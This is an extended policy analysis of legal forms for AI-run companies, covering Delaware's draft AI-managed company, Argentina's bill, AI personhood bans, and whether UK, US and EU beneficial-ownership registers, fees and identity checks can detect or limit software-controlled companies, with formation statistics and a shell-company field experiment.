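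A cap on AICs would not limit the number of AI-run companies either, because a founder who dislikes the committee can form an LLC for $110 and let an AI run it. The founder would give up the broader shield and the chance to ask for exemptions from state rules. These exemptions could cover any regulation or license the applicant lists, although the responsible agency can refuse, and criminal and consumer-protection laws always apply. The draft excludes only one line of business, banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled, said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would do it.

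### What the public could see

The public certificate of formation would name the AIC, its member and its registered agent, describe the company's purpose, and state that an AI manages it. Every AIC would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, so anyone with access to the register could count them. Ordinary filings don't let anyone count AI-run LLCs.

The certificate is not allowed to contain anything else, so it could not name the human representative. The AIC would therefore disclose less than the A-corp, which would have to disclose its human owners. A new owner of either would go on the public record, but an AIC's record might show only the name of another LLC.

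Applications, test reports and other records that the state obtains would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. These records include the applicant's account of the risks to the public, its plan for shutting the AI down, and any criminal convictions among its key staff. Officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. The committee may publish interim reports and must publish a final one within six months after the last test ends. Its rules and decisions would also be exempt from the usual administrative procedures and judicial review.

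Businesses that deal with an AIC would learn more than the general public. Before any transaction, the AIC would have to tell them the member's name and contact details, when the test ends and where to complain. It would also have to tell them that Delaware does not endorse the product, and that by going ahead they accept the Court of Chancery as the only court for disputes. These warnings would be useful to a business that chooses to deal with an AIC, but a bystander harmed by the AI would not receive them.

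### The bill's progress and Comer's letter

Quinn reported that, as of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

James Comer sent his letter on October 26, before the legislature had a bill to debate. In the headline of a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he announced an investigation of "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in the initiative. According to TechSpot, he asked for details of any safety assessments and of industry's role in the plan, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

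Comer's questions are reasonable, given Norm Ai's role and the secrecy provisions. But a federal law that blocked the AIC without also covering ordinary companies would leave those companies available to AI owners, while removing the only form that requires an owner to announce the AI, keep its records and hold capital against its mistakes.

### Argentina's unlimited promoter

Argentina's bill for a "non-human corporation" would require a human representative, as Delaware's would, but it would also make the promoter, who sets up the company, liable without limit.

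Suppose a company with $50,000 causes $400,000 of harm. If its owners had limited liability, its victims could collect only $50,000. Under the Argentine rule, the victims could pursue the promoter for the other $350,000. Dividing the business among many companies would not protect the promoter's money under this rule, or under the similar one that Arbel and colleagues would consider for A-corps.

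A promoter with no savings, or with assets that Argentine courts cannot reach, has little to fear from unlimited liability. Someone who wanted to avoid the risk might pay such a person to act as promoter. The human representative would not solve this problem, because a person can accept lawsuits and sign forms without having money or control over the software.

It is also unclear who would choose the new form. A founder who can get limited liability from an ordinary company and let an AI make its decisions has a strong reason to do that. The Argentine corporation would appeal mainly to people who need the law to recognize the AI's role openly and are confident that the AI won't cause expensive harm. It might therefore be both safer and less common than Delaware's version.

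### Bans on AI personhood

Some states have moved in the other direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals, bodies of water and other parts of nature. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Much of the concern was about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals, which may explain why these laws have little to do with companies.

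An ordinary AI-run company can easily fall outside such a ban, because only the company has to be a legal person. When Luna orders stock, the seller contracts with the company that operates the shop. The same is true of Bayern's LLC, which can also fall outside the ban because the software holds no office in it.

Delaware's draft is more likely to conflict with a law like Idaho's, because it gives the AI an office. Its definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. An Idaho bill that copied this wording would come very close to what Idaho law forbids. The legislature could still pass the bill, because it can always make an exception to its own earlier statute, but the bill's author would have to state the exception openly or use different wording.

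An Idaho court might also have to decide whether to recognize an AIC from Delaware. The AIC's lawyers could argue that the court needs to recognize only the company, and that its choice of manager is an internal matter for Delaware law. The other side could answer that the AI's signature has legal effect only because Delaware treats the AI as a kind of person. The first argument seems stronger because Delaware's draft does not let the AI own anything or sue anyone, and the company owes any debts that result from the AI's decisions.

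Lawmakers who want to stop AI from running companies would do better to regulate whether AI can hold management positions than whether it can be a legal person. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would forbid AI systems to serve as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity. That would clearly rule out an Ohio version of the AIC. It would be less effective against a company whose human manager approves everything an AI proposes, because the AI would hold no formal position.

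## Can a register show who or what controls a company?

To detect a company whose human manager merely approves what an AI proposes, officials would have to check who makes the decisions, not just who holds the job titles. Many governments already try to do this for human owners through beneficial-ownership registers, which record the people who ultimately own or control companies, even when other names appear on the ordinary filings. Lawmakers created these registers to find criminals behind shell companies, and assumed that a person would always be in control.

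### What a company has to report

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created the American register, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, began collecting reports in January 2024. The register now covers hardly any American companies, but its original rules deal with control in unusual detail. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains those rules.

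A company had to report its beneficial owners unless it belonged to one of 23 exempt categories, such as banks and listed companies. Beneficial owners were all individuals who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. An individual had substantial control if they were a senior officer, could appoint or remove certain officers or most of the board, were an important decision-maker on the company's business, finances or structure, or had any other form of substantial control. A legal entity could not be a beneficial owner, so a company owned by another company normally had to name the people who owned or controlled it through that other company.

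For each person, the company gave a name, date of birth, address and the number and image of an identity document, such as a passport. Companies formed since the start of 2024 also had to name their "company applicants", meaning the person who filed the founding document and the person who directed the filing, if different. Reporting was free, and companies had 30 days to report changes. The identity document helped to show that a person existed, but FinCEN relied on the company's certification that the report was true to establish what that person owned or controlled.

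The public could not see the reports. FinCEN could share them with federal investigators, with state and local police who had a court's authorization, with foreign authorities that asked through a federal agency, and with banks checking their customers. Anyone who willfully filed a false report, or willfully failed to file one, risked a civil penalty of $591 a day, a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

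Britain has had a public register since 2016. According to the government's *Summary guidance for companies*, an officer of each company is responsible for identifying its "people with significant control". These are people who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. Anyone can search the register for free. Knowingly filing false information can lead to two years in prison.

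Each European Union country keeps its own register under common rules. The usual threshold is also more than 25 percent, but an EU regulation will change it to 25 percent or more in July 2027. If four shareholders each own 25 percent of a company, the American rules would have required all four names, while the British rules require the names of only those who have control in some other way.

### Filling in the form for software

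Suppose a woman owns all of a company that sells phone cases online, and an AI makes every business decision. All three registers would list her because she owns the company. Her entry would be accurate, but it would be the same if she ran the shop herself. The registers record who has the power to control a company, and she keeps that power even if she hasn't looked at the business for a year. None of the three forms includes a question about whether software makes the decisions.

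The American rules would nevertheless have covered AI-run companies fairly well, by accident. They exempted "large operating companies", but only those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in yearly sales and a physical office there. An AI-run company with three employees would therefore have had to report even if it had $50 million in sales. Owners could not pool employees across several companies to reach the threshold. Each company also had to file its own report, so someone with a thousand small AI-run companies would have had to file a thousand, though an AI could presumably have prepared them.

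FinCEN has said that an outside management firm cannot be a beneficial owner because it is not an individual, but that a company must report anyone who exercises substantial control through the firm. FinCEN might have applied the same reasoning to the AI. The company would not report the AI itself, but it might have to report a person who steered the company's main decisions by writing the AI's instructions. It probably would not have to report an engineer at the model's developer who had never heard of the company.

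The form is much harder to complete for Bayern's memberless LLC. Nobody owns any of it, nobody holds an office or can appoint anyone, and a program makes the important decisions. When FinCEN considered companies in which no individual owns 25 percent, it said it "expects that every reporting company will be substantially controlled by one or more individuals". Bayern's LLC could not truthfully meet that expectation, because naming the departed founder as its controller would be false and naming nobody would leave out what FinCEN considers the minimum.

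But the founder would probably have appeared elsewhere in the report, as a company applicant. FinCEN did not let companies remove an applicant who no longer had anything to do with them, so the register would have kept the name of the person who, in LoPucki's account, launches the software and walks away. The applicant rule would have worked less well for subsidiaries the software later formed by itself, because an applicant also had to be an individual.

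In Britain, a company must have a human director, but its only shareholder could be an American LLC with no members. The company would have to look through the LLC for a person with significant control and would find nobody. *Register of persons with significant control*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that founders who have no person or legal entity to register file a statement saying so. An algorithmic entity, like an ordinary company with five equal shareholders, could therefore truthfully state in a public filing that nobody controls it.

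The EU has instead required companies to name a senior manager in the beneficial owner's place if they have tried every means and still cannot identify an owner. A German company whose managing director signs whatever an AI produces could then list that director, and a reader might not realize that the search for an owner had failed. From July 2027, the company will have to state, with reasons, that it has no beneficial owner or could not determine one, and give its senior managers' details separately. This is better for finding algorithmic entities because it distinguishes holding an office from having control.

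| | US, as first designed | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 25% or more | More than 25% | More than 25%; 25% or more from July 2027 |
| AI-run company with one human owner | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Company that no human controls | FinCEN expected at least one name | A statement that nobody qualifies | A senior manager; from July 2027, also a statement that there is no known owner |
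| Who can look | Authorities and banks | Anyone | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |

### What is left of the American register

In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. The act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and "would not be highly useful" to investigators, and if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) records that all three officials agreed. It also repeats the bureau's earlier estimate that companies would spend $21.7 billion worth of labor on their first reports in the first year. The estimated average over five years was $6.9 billion a year for first reports and $2 billion a year for updates.

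A final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that FinCEN would delete the information it had already collected about anyone it reasonably believes is a US person. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but a foreign company whose owners are all US persons doesn't have to report anyone.

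The Treasury's main argument is that most small businesses are honest and should not have to bear this cost. Most surely are, but a register has to include them because officials cannot tell in advance which companies are dishonest. The exemption also depends on where the company was formed, not on where its owner lives. An owner who lives abroad must report if they use a foreign company registered in the United States but not if they use a Delaware LLC, so anyone who wants to stay off the register can lawfully choose the LLC.

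A major rule must normally wait 60 days before taking effect. FinCEN claimed an exception to this wait, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the exception did not apply. The 60 days have since passed, and the office did not consider whether the exemption itself was lawful.

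That question is now before a federal court in Oregon, where 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), the states argue that the Treasury has exempted more than 99.9 percent of the companies originally required to report and so has in effect repealed the act. The Treasury replies that the act allows it to exempt whole classes of companies. The wording about classes helps the Treasury, but Congress is unlikely to have meant the exception to cover nearly everyone the act was written for.

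The states also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting records, a process they say it plans to finish by February 2027. Oregon's attorney general argues in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026) that the exemption makes it harder for state investigators to trace money. The law firm Sidley reported in November that the exemptions remained in force and that it was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting records (*State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*).

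The act is still law. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined in October to hear two cases against it. A future administration could therefore restore the reporting requirement with a new rule, but it would have to collect any deleted information again.

Pillsbury's *CTA Update* (2026) names New York as the only state with a similar law, and its scope has also shrunk. New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect in January 2026, but it relies on the federal definition of a reporting company, which FinCEN had already narrowed. The legislature passed a bill to separate the two laws, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026). The state act now applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States and authorized to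 do business in New York, and CMM's *New York LLC Transparency Act* notes that even these need not report owners who are US persons. The law firm Willkie expects few filings, because almost all foreign companies operating in the United States do so through an American subsidiary.

So an AI-run LLC formed in Delaware or New York doesn't currently report its owners to either register, and neither does Bayern's memberless LLC. However, the tax authority and the company's bank still ask for a human.

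### Europe's limit on public access

An EU directive of 2018 opened the registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision on November 22, 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg. The court held that letting anyone look up an owner's personal and financial details seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went further than necessary to prevent money laundering. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries quickly closed their registers to the public.

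The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive builds on this by giving access to these journalists and groups, to academic researchers and to people about to do business with a company, among others. Member states had until July 2026 to put these provisions into national law.

The court had good reason to worry about owners' privacy, but restricting access makes it harder to search a whole register. Anyone can download the British register and list every company that reports no controller, or every person who controls more than a hundred companies. A journalist who has to justify access will more often look up companies that are already under suspicion. A search of the whole register is more likely to find an algorithmic entity that has not yet attracted attention.

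### What audits of the British register found

The British register is public, so outsiders have been able to audit it. For the best-known audit, *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists searched the records of around 4 million companies for entries that broke the rules or were implausible. About 4,000 beneficial owners had recorded birth dates that made them younger than two. Five people together controlled more than 6,000 companies. About 10,000 companies named a foreign company as their owner where the rules seemed to require a person.

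More than 300,000 companies also stated that they had no beneficial owner, and more than 300 belonged to ownership loops in which a company appeared to control itself. These loops resemble Bayern's cross-owned LLCs. Most were probably mistakes, but a computer found them in a public dataset just by following each owner to the next. Delaware's public register does not name the members of LLCs, so nobody could run the same search there.

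Many of the false birth dates were presumably typing errors, and some of the 300,000 companies really had no one above the threshold. But the method could detect only entries that looked wrong. It would have missed a false entry with a plausible name, age and address, so the audit provides a lot of evidence about careless filing but very little about competent lying.

Britain has a stricter register for foreign companies that own property there. Since 2022, these companies have had to identify their beneficial owners, and a regulated professional has to verify the information. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani, Andy Summers and colleagues matched this register to land records covering roughly 150,000 properties and found that essential information about the owners was missing or hidden from the public for about 70 percent of them. They blamed this mainly on the design of the law,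 especially its treatment of trusts, and less on owners who ignored it. So a register can fail to name the real owner even when most people comply.

Neither study traced who really controlled a random sample of companies, so neither gives an overall error rate. Both also predate the identity checks that Britain introduced in November 2025. Those checks should remove most of the infant owners, but they will not show whether a real adult listed as a company's owner controls it.

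### Why nominees defeat a register of names

FinCEN's rules did not count a person who acted only as someone else's nominee, agent or custodian as a beneficial owner, so that the company would report the person they acted for. British law also defines a company's controller as whoever holds the real power. A company that passes off a nominee as its controller therefore breaks the rules in both the United States and Britain.

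A register can't easily show who controls a company because the company supplies the information. A nominee may hold all the shares and have signed a private agreement to vote as instructed, which the register doesn't record. The registrar sees a real person with a real passport who holds 100 percent of the shares, as it would with an honest owner. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to learn who gives the instructions and who receives the money, usually from bank records, messages or the nominee.

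A register entry can be accurate and still not show that an AI controls the company. When a human hides behind a nominee, the entry is false and someone has committed an offense. Suppose instead that a man accepts $500 to become the sole owner of an AI-run company, with no side agreement, and never looks at it again. Nobody has lied, and the register correctly names him as the beneficial owner, because he has the legal power to dismiss the AI and take the company's money. But few people would set up such a company for money, as with LoPucki's founder who walks away.

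An investigator can still find nominees in a register by counting the companies listed under each person, which takes seconds if the register identifies people consistently. A person willing to lend their name to one company will often lend it to many, and someone who appears to control 1,200 unrelated companies is probably not making their decisions. Counting would be a useful check on large groups of AI-run companies, because anyone founding thousands of them must either reuse a few names or recruit many people. A high count would not prove that AI was involved, since firms that form companies for others also reuse names.

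### Leads for investigators, and LoPucki's doubts

LoPucki wrote that most American states sell anonymous companies and that "the assurance of anonymity is perfect." These states don't ask who owns a company, so they cannot reveal the owner's name. He therefore doubted that governments could detect algorithmic entities, and for American companies his doubt is about as well founded now as it was in 2018.

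The best argument for registers is that they can be useful even when they're inaccurate. Investigators rarely expect a criminal to file an honest report, but they can compare a name, an address or a link to another company with other records. Banks in Britain and the EU have to tell the register when their own information about a customer's owners doesn't match it. Even a false name can lead to a front man, and LoPucki's own evidence suggests that front men usually talk once the police arrive.

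A duty to report also creates an offense that is easier to prove than money laundering, because prosecutors only have to show that someone knowingly filed a false statement. In 2018 a British court ordered Kevin Brewer, a businessman, to pay more than £12,000 for registering companies in the names of politicians without their consent. He said he had done it to expose how little the registrar checked. The case shows that prosecutors can use the offense, but Brewer was easy to catch because he had publicized his own false filings.

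The offense would be less effective against an algorithmic entity. FinCEN's rules made individuals liable if they filed or supplied false information, caused the company not to report, or were senior officers when it failed to report. A founder who lied at the beginning would be liable. If the founder reported honestly and then left, and the software later failed to file an update, there might be no person to prosecute. The company would owe $591 a day, or about $216,000 a year, which is a large sum for a small business but not for a rich one.

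The leads are more useful when fewer innocent companies produce the same ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Britain had 1,000 algorithmic entities, all truthfully reporting that nobody controlled them, and that 300,000 innocent companies reported the same. An official who investigated these companies at random would find an algorithmic entity about once in 300 attempts. Now suppose that all 1,000 algorithmic entities, but only 2,000 of the innocent companies, also had an American LLC with no named members as their sole shareholder. If the official investigated only companies with both features, one in three would be an algorithmic entity. A register full of errors could therefore still narrow a search, if it records the links between companies and if officials can search all of it at once.

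LoPucki is therefore right that a register cannot determine who controls a company, but wrong to treat detection as hopeless in every place that has one. A complete, searchable register would probably expose careless founders, rings of companies and overused nominees. It would miss a founder who paid a different person to be the real owner of each company. It would also reveal nothing about AI unless the form included a question about it, such as whether software can sign contracts or spend money without a person's prior approval. That question would be easy to add, and an owner with nothing to hide would have little reason to lie. The answers would at least give governments their first count of companies that admit to being AI-run.

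Officials could settle much of the disagreement by auditing companies chosen at random. They would use bank, tax and communications records to trace who really made the decisions and received the money, then compare the results with the register. The sample would have to be large, because if one company in a thousand had no human controller, auditors would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Officials could also set up test companies behind nominees and see how many of them investigators identified, much as Sharman tested the firms that sell companies. In the United States, FinCEN could begin by comparing the reports it already holds with banks' records of the same companies' owners, but it would have to do this before deleting the reports.

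## Do identity checks and fees reduce the number of companies founded?

Registers help investigators once a company exists, while fees and identity checks take effect earlier, when someone is deciding whether to found another. Britain has raised its fees twice since 2024 and now makes directors prove who they are, so it offers a real-world test of whether such rules reduce how many companies are founded.

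### The price of one more company

A founder who cares only about money will create another company as long as they expect it to bring in more than it costs. The costs are the filing fee (f), the identity check (c), the yearly pay of any nominee (n) and the yearly upkeep (u). If the company will last L years and bring in r a year, it is worth founding when rL > f + c + (n + u)L.

The number of companies that exist also depends on how quickly they dissolve. If there are N companies, founders create F more each year, and a share d of existing companies dissolves each year, then N changes by F − dN a year and stops changing when it reaches F/d. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 815,280 companies were founded and 787,261 dissolved in the year to March 2026. That makes d about 14.4 percent and the average life of a company, 1/d, about seven years.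 F/d is roughly 5.65 million, a little above the 5.48 million companies then on the register.

A lasting 10 percent fall in foundings would therefore eventually reduce the stock of companies by 10 percent, but only half of that reduction would come in the first four or five years. Closing dead companies faster, so that d rises from 14.4 to 16 percent, would have the same effect.

Companies House now charges £100 to register a company online and £50 for the yearly confirmation statement, so a founder would pay £1 million to form 10,000 British companies and £500,000 a year to keep them. With the registration fee spread over seven years, each company costs about £64 a year. Before February 2026 the charges were £50 and £34, or about £41 a year on the same basis.

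Suppose, using invented figures, that 7,000 of the 10,000 companies would bring in £50 a year each, 2,900 would bring in £500, and 100 would each cheat customers out of £20,000. At the old charges, all 10,000 are worth founding. At the new charges, the founder drops the 7,000, which cuts foundings by 70 percent but leaves the amount of fraud unchanged. A flat fee high enough to make the frauds unprofitable would also stop nearly every honest company. And a company set up for a quick fraud may be gone before its first confirmation statement is due, so its founder would pay only £100.

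Fees work a little better against owners who divide one business among many companies to protect its money. Suppose a business has £100,000, and each year there is a one in five chance that a court takes everything one of its companies holds. If the money is spread evenly over n companies, the owner expects to lose £20,000/n a year and pays £64n in charges. The total cost is lowest when n is the square root of 20,000/64, or about 18. At the old charges the best number was about 22, and at ten times the current ones it would be 6. Higher charges therefore reduce the number of companies, but only in proportion to the square root of the increase. The charge would have to be about £10,000 a year per company before even a second company was not worth having.

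### How many companies may one person stand behind?

In Britain, a director verifies their identity once and receives a personal code that they can use for every later appointment. The government's own verification service is free, and British law does not limit how many companies one person may direct. One willing human could therefore be the verified director of all 10,000 companies after a single check.

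A limit on directorships raises the number of people needed to run many companies. Under India's Companies Act 2013, a person can be a director of at most 20 companies at once, of which at most ten can be public. An ordinary private company in India needs two directors, so 10,000 of them need at least 1,000 people.

The table shows the British example, where each company needs only one director, under different limits. Each nominee is assumed to want £10,000 a year, however many companies they serve. The first row uses the 4,000 directorships that LoPucki reported for the busiest nominees.

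| Companies per person | Nominees for 10,000 companies | Yearly nominee cost per company | Yearly cost per company with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3 | £3 | £67 |
| 20 | 500 | £500 | £564 |
| 5 | 2,000 | £2,000 | £2,064 |

A cap of 20 would therefore add far more to the cost of each company than both recent fee rises, and would cost someone with one company nothing. This estimate depends on the assumption about pay, though, because someone who lends their name to 20 companies takes less risk than someone who lends it to 4,000 and might accept much less money.

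The cap's effect also depends on how many people are willing to be nominees, and there may be many. Britain has roughly 55 million adults. If one in a thousand would lend their name, a cap of 20 would still leave room for 1.1 million companies, more than a year's foundings. In March 2026 Companies House discovered that people in one community in Northern Ireland had answered offers on social media and sold their personal details, which criminals used to set up fraudulent companies. It then flagged every application from the area for extra checks. These nominees were easier to find because they were recruited in one place. But any scheme that needs 500 people is harder to keep secret than one that needs three, and the price of a nominee should rise as the most willing people are used up.

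A cap has to cover every legal form that would serve the same purpose. India's cap covers companies but not limited liability partnerships, which LoPucki found to be the Indian legal form most open to control by software.

### What happened in Britain

According to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*, the fee for founding a company online rose from £12 to £50 in May 2024 and to £100 on February 1, 2026. Companies House sets its fees to reflect the cost of its services, so deterring founders was not the stated aim of either rise. Since November 18, 2025, a company's directors have had to verify their identity before it can be incorporated, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). People with significant control have until 14 days after incorporation to verify theirs.

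The figures below come from five quarterly Companies House releases: *Incorporated companies in the UK, April to June 2025*, *Incorporated companies in the UK, July to September 2025*, *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026), *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) and *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. Most of the 2024 figures are calculated by subtraction, using the changes and yearly totals that Companies House reports.

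| Quarter | Incorporations | Change on a year earlier | Dissolutions | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 217,815 | | 162,485 | Fee rises to £50 in May |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 191,683 | | 170,597 | |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 181,261 | | 203,584 | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 211,112 | | 190,147 | |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 209,798 | −3.7% | 185,336 | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 215,982 | +12.7% | 234,373 | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 184,888 | +2.0% | 176,716 | Identity checks from November 18 |
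| Jan–Mar 2026 | 204,612 | −3.1% | 190,836 | Fee rises to £100 in February |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 192,287 | −8.3% | 156,515 | |

Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, July to September 2024* reported that foundings fell by 12 percent, back to 2022 levels, in the first full quarter after the 2024 fee rise. A year later, foundings had almost recovered, although the fee was still £50. Either the effect was temporary, or growing demand hid it. New legislation against economic crime also took effect in March 2024, according to Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025*, so the fee was not the only change that year.

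The identity checks had a much sharper effect at first. Mobunti, a firm that sells data on new companies, counts those with valid postcodes each week. Its *17th to 23rd Nov 2025 Company Formation Statistics* (2025) shows 10,236 foundings in the week the checks began, down 38 percent from 16,514 the week before. Its *24th to 30th Nov 2025 Newly Formed Companies Data* (2025) shows 10,774 the following week, still 26 percent below average.

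Some of this was due to timing. On November 17, the last day without checks, founders had created 2,800 companies by noon, and Mobunti's *Posts from November 2025* (2025) predicted more than 5,000 by the end of the day. People who hurried to register that Monday would otherwise have done so later, so the rush raised the number of registrations in the weeks before the checks and lowered it in the weeks after.

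Quarterly figures smooth out most of the rush. Foundings usually fall in the autumn, but the drop between the third and fourth quarters grew from 5.4 percent in 2024 to 14.4 percent in 2025. If they had fallen by 5.4 percent again, founders would have created about 204,000 companies in the last quarter of 2025, about 19,000 more than they did. SME Web's *New incorporations down in 2025* cites a report that also describes the fall as unusually steep and lists the identity rules as a probable contributing cause. But a single earlier year is a weak baseline, and foundings in the quarter were still 2 percent higher than a year before.

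Both the checks and the £100 fee were in place for most of the first half of 2026. Founders created 396,899 companies in those six months, 5.7 percent fewer than in the first half of 2025. This is probably the best single estimate of the measures' combined effect, but it is rough. The economy may have changed, and the registrar changed how it compiles its statistics in the spring. Its online services were also down from June 12 to 16, which may have delayed some filings.

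Monthly figures help a little to separate the effect of the fee from that of the checks. Your Company Formations, a formation agent, counted 71,687 foundings in January, 3.4 percent more than a year earlier, when the checks already applied but the fee was still £50. Foundings fell to 60,463 in February, down 10.3 percent on the year, and rose to 74,101 in March, down 3.2 percent. Founders seem to have rushed to register before the fee rose, with foundings recovering after the February dip. The closure of the registration system until 9 a.m. on 2 February also lowered that month's total, but Mobunti's *16th to 22nd Feb 2026 Newly Formed Companies Data* (2026) still shows foundings 15 percent below average in the third week. The official totals for April, May and June were 67,059, 62,091 and 63,137, all below the monthly average of about 69,900 for the same months of 2025. The decline therefore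 continued after March, but these figures don't show how much of it was due to the fee.

Blocked applications explain very little of the fall. In the year to March 2026, Companies House stopped 9,556 suspicious incorporation applications, up from 2,302 the year before. The increase equals 0.9 percent of that year's foundings. For AI-run companies, the kind of application Companies House blocks is more relevant than the total, because software could produce applications in bulk. Credit Connect's *New Companies House measures begin*, describing an earlier progress report, mentions that some rejected applications showed signs of mass incorporation at particular addresses.

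Founders from abroad seem to have reacted much more strongly. Lancashire Business View's *New business barometer shows surge in UK software and AI company formation* reports a formation agent's finding that foreign company registrations fell by 49.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. An extra £50 should matter about as much to founders abroad as to those in Britain, so the identity check is the likelier cause. It may have stopped fraudsters, or honest people whose documents are harder to verify remotely, or led both to register elsewhere.

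The same barometer shows registrations in software publishing up by 45.4 percent, and Your Company Formations found that software development companies grew by 10.8 percent even in February. Software companies aren't necessarily run by AI, but theirs is the sector where one would first expect AI-run companies, and these figures show no sign that identity checks and fees have deterred founders there.

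These results mostly describe people who start one company at a time. They may understate the effect of a fee on someone whose AI agents start a thousand companies, and overstate the effect of an identity check, which that person needs to pass only once.

### Closing companies faster

British company foundings rose by 1.7 percent between the year to March 2025 and the year to March 2026, while dissolutions rose by 8.3 percent. The larger rise in dissolutions lowered the level at which the register would settle under the F/d formula from about 5.95 million companies to about 5.65 million.

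Net company creation can be a misleading measure here because it also falls when companies are removed from the register. In *Britain's Company Churn*, Poleg puts it at 400,000 in the year to its 2021 peak and 24,000 in the latest year, but warns that part of the fall is administrative, because Companies House is clearing out its register. Many of the companies it removes were doing no business, and some had never done any.

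Identity verification should add to the removals. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements by November 11 and another 11.4 percent were on a route toward compliance or enforcement. That second group is more than 600,000 of the 5.5 million companies on the register. Directors were first prosecuted over identity verification in September, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

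It is too early to see the effect in the strike-off figures. Companies House removed 66,206 companies from the register in April 2026 and 62,592 in May, but only 27,717 in June, when it paused some of this work after the outage. The low June figure makes the register appear to have grown healthily in the spring, but the missing removals will presumably appear in later months' figures.

Strike-offs for missed paperwork mainly remove neglected companies. Software is good at keeping up with paperwork, and an AI-run company with a verified director and an agent that files every form on time would survive all of these measures.

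### Global Shell Games

The British figures count companies, so they can't show how many founders got around the checks. Global Shell Games, the field experiment whose first round LoPucki cited, tested that directly by asking firms to break the rules when selling companies.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. The researchers found the firms through Google searches, and 1,785 were in the United States. They wrote to the firms as 21 fictitious consultants, each with a common male name from his supposed country, and approached each firm twice, at least three months apart. Every email asked for a company, gave ordinary reasons such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers varied the customer's nationality and other details at random, so that some customers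 looked much riskier than others. *Global Shell Games*, the original report, lists would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers among the characters.

A reply counted as compliant if the firm demanded a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it required no identification. The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches, and the results were slightly worse.

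| Result, as a share of all approaches | First round, 2010–11 | Second round, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Compliant | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly compliant | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Among firms that replied, the share that wanted no identification rose from the 22 percent that LoPucki cited to about 26 percent. The researchers' "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers an untraceable company, fell from 11 to 10. They treat this comparison cautiously because the second search for firms was more thorough and some firms had closed in the meantime. The safest conclusion is that a decade of new rules brought no visible improvement.

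Firms in the rich countries that promote identification rules followed them less often than firms in tax havens. In the first round, a customer had to approach more than 25 offshore firms on average to find one that would offer a company without identification, but only about ten firms in OECD countries. Most American firms never answered. Of the 660 that did, 274 offered a company without identification and only 62 asked for any.

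Customers' apparent risk made little difference to how firms behaved, and firms sometimes complied less when the risk was higher. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that offering to pay a premium lowered compliance, while mentioning international law had no significant effect. Customers who seemed corrupt got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply to them were less likely to follow the rules. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) discusses a part of the experiment that covered 1,264 firms in 182 countries. The researchers' university ethics boards had approved the deception it involved.

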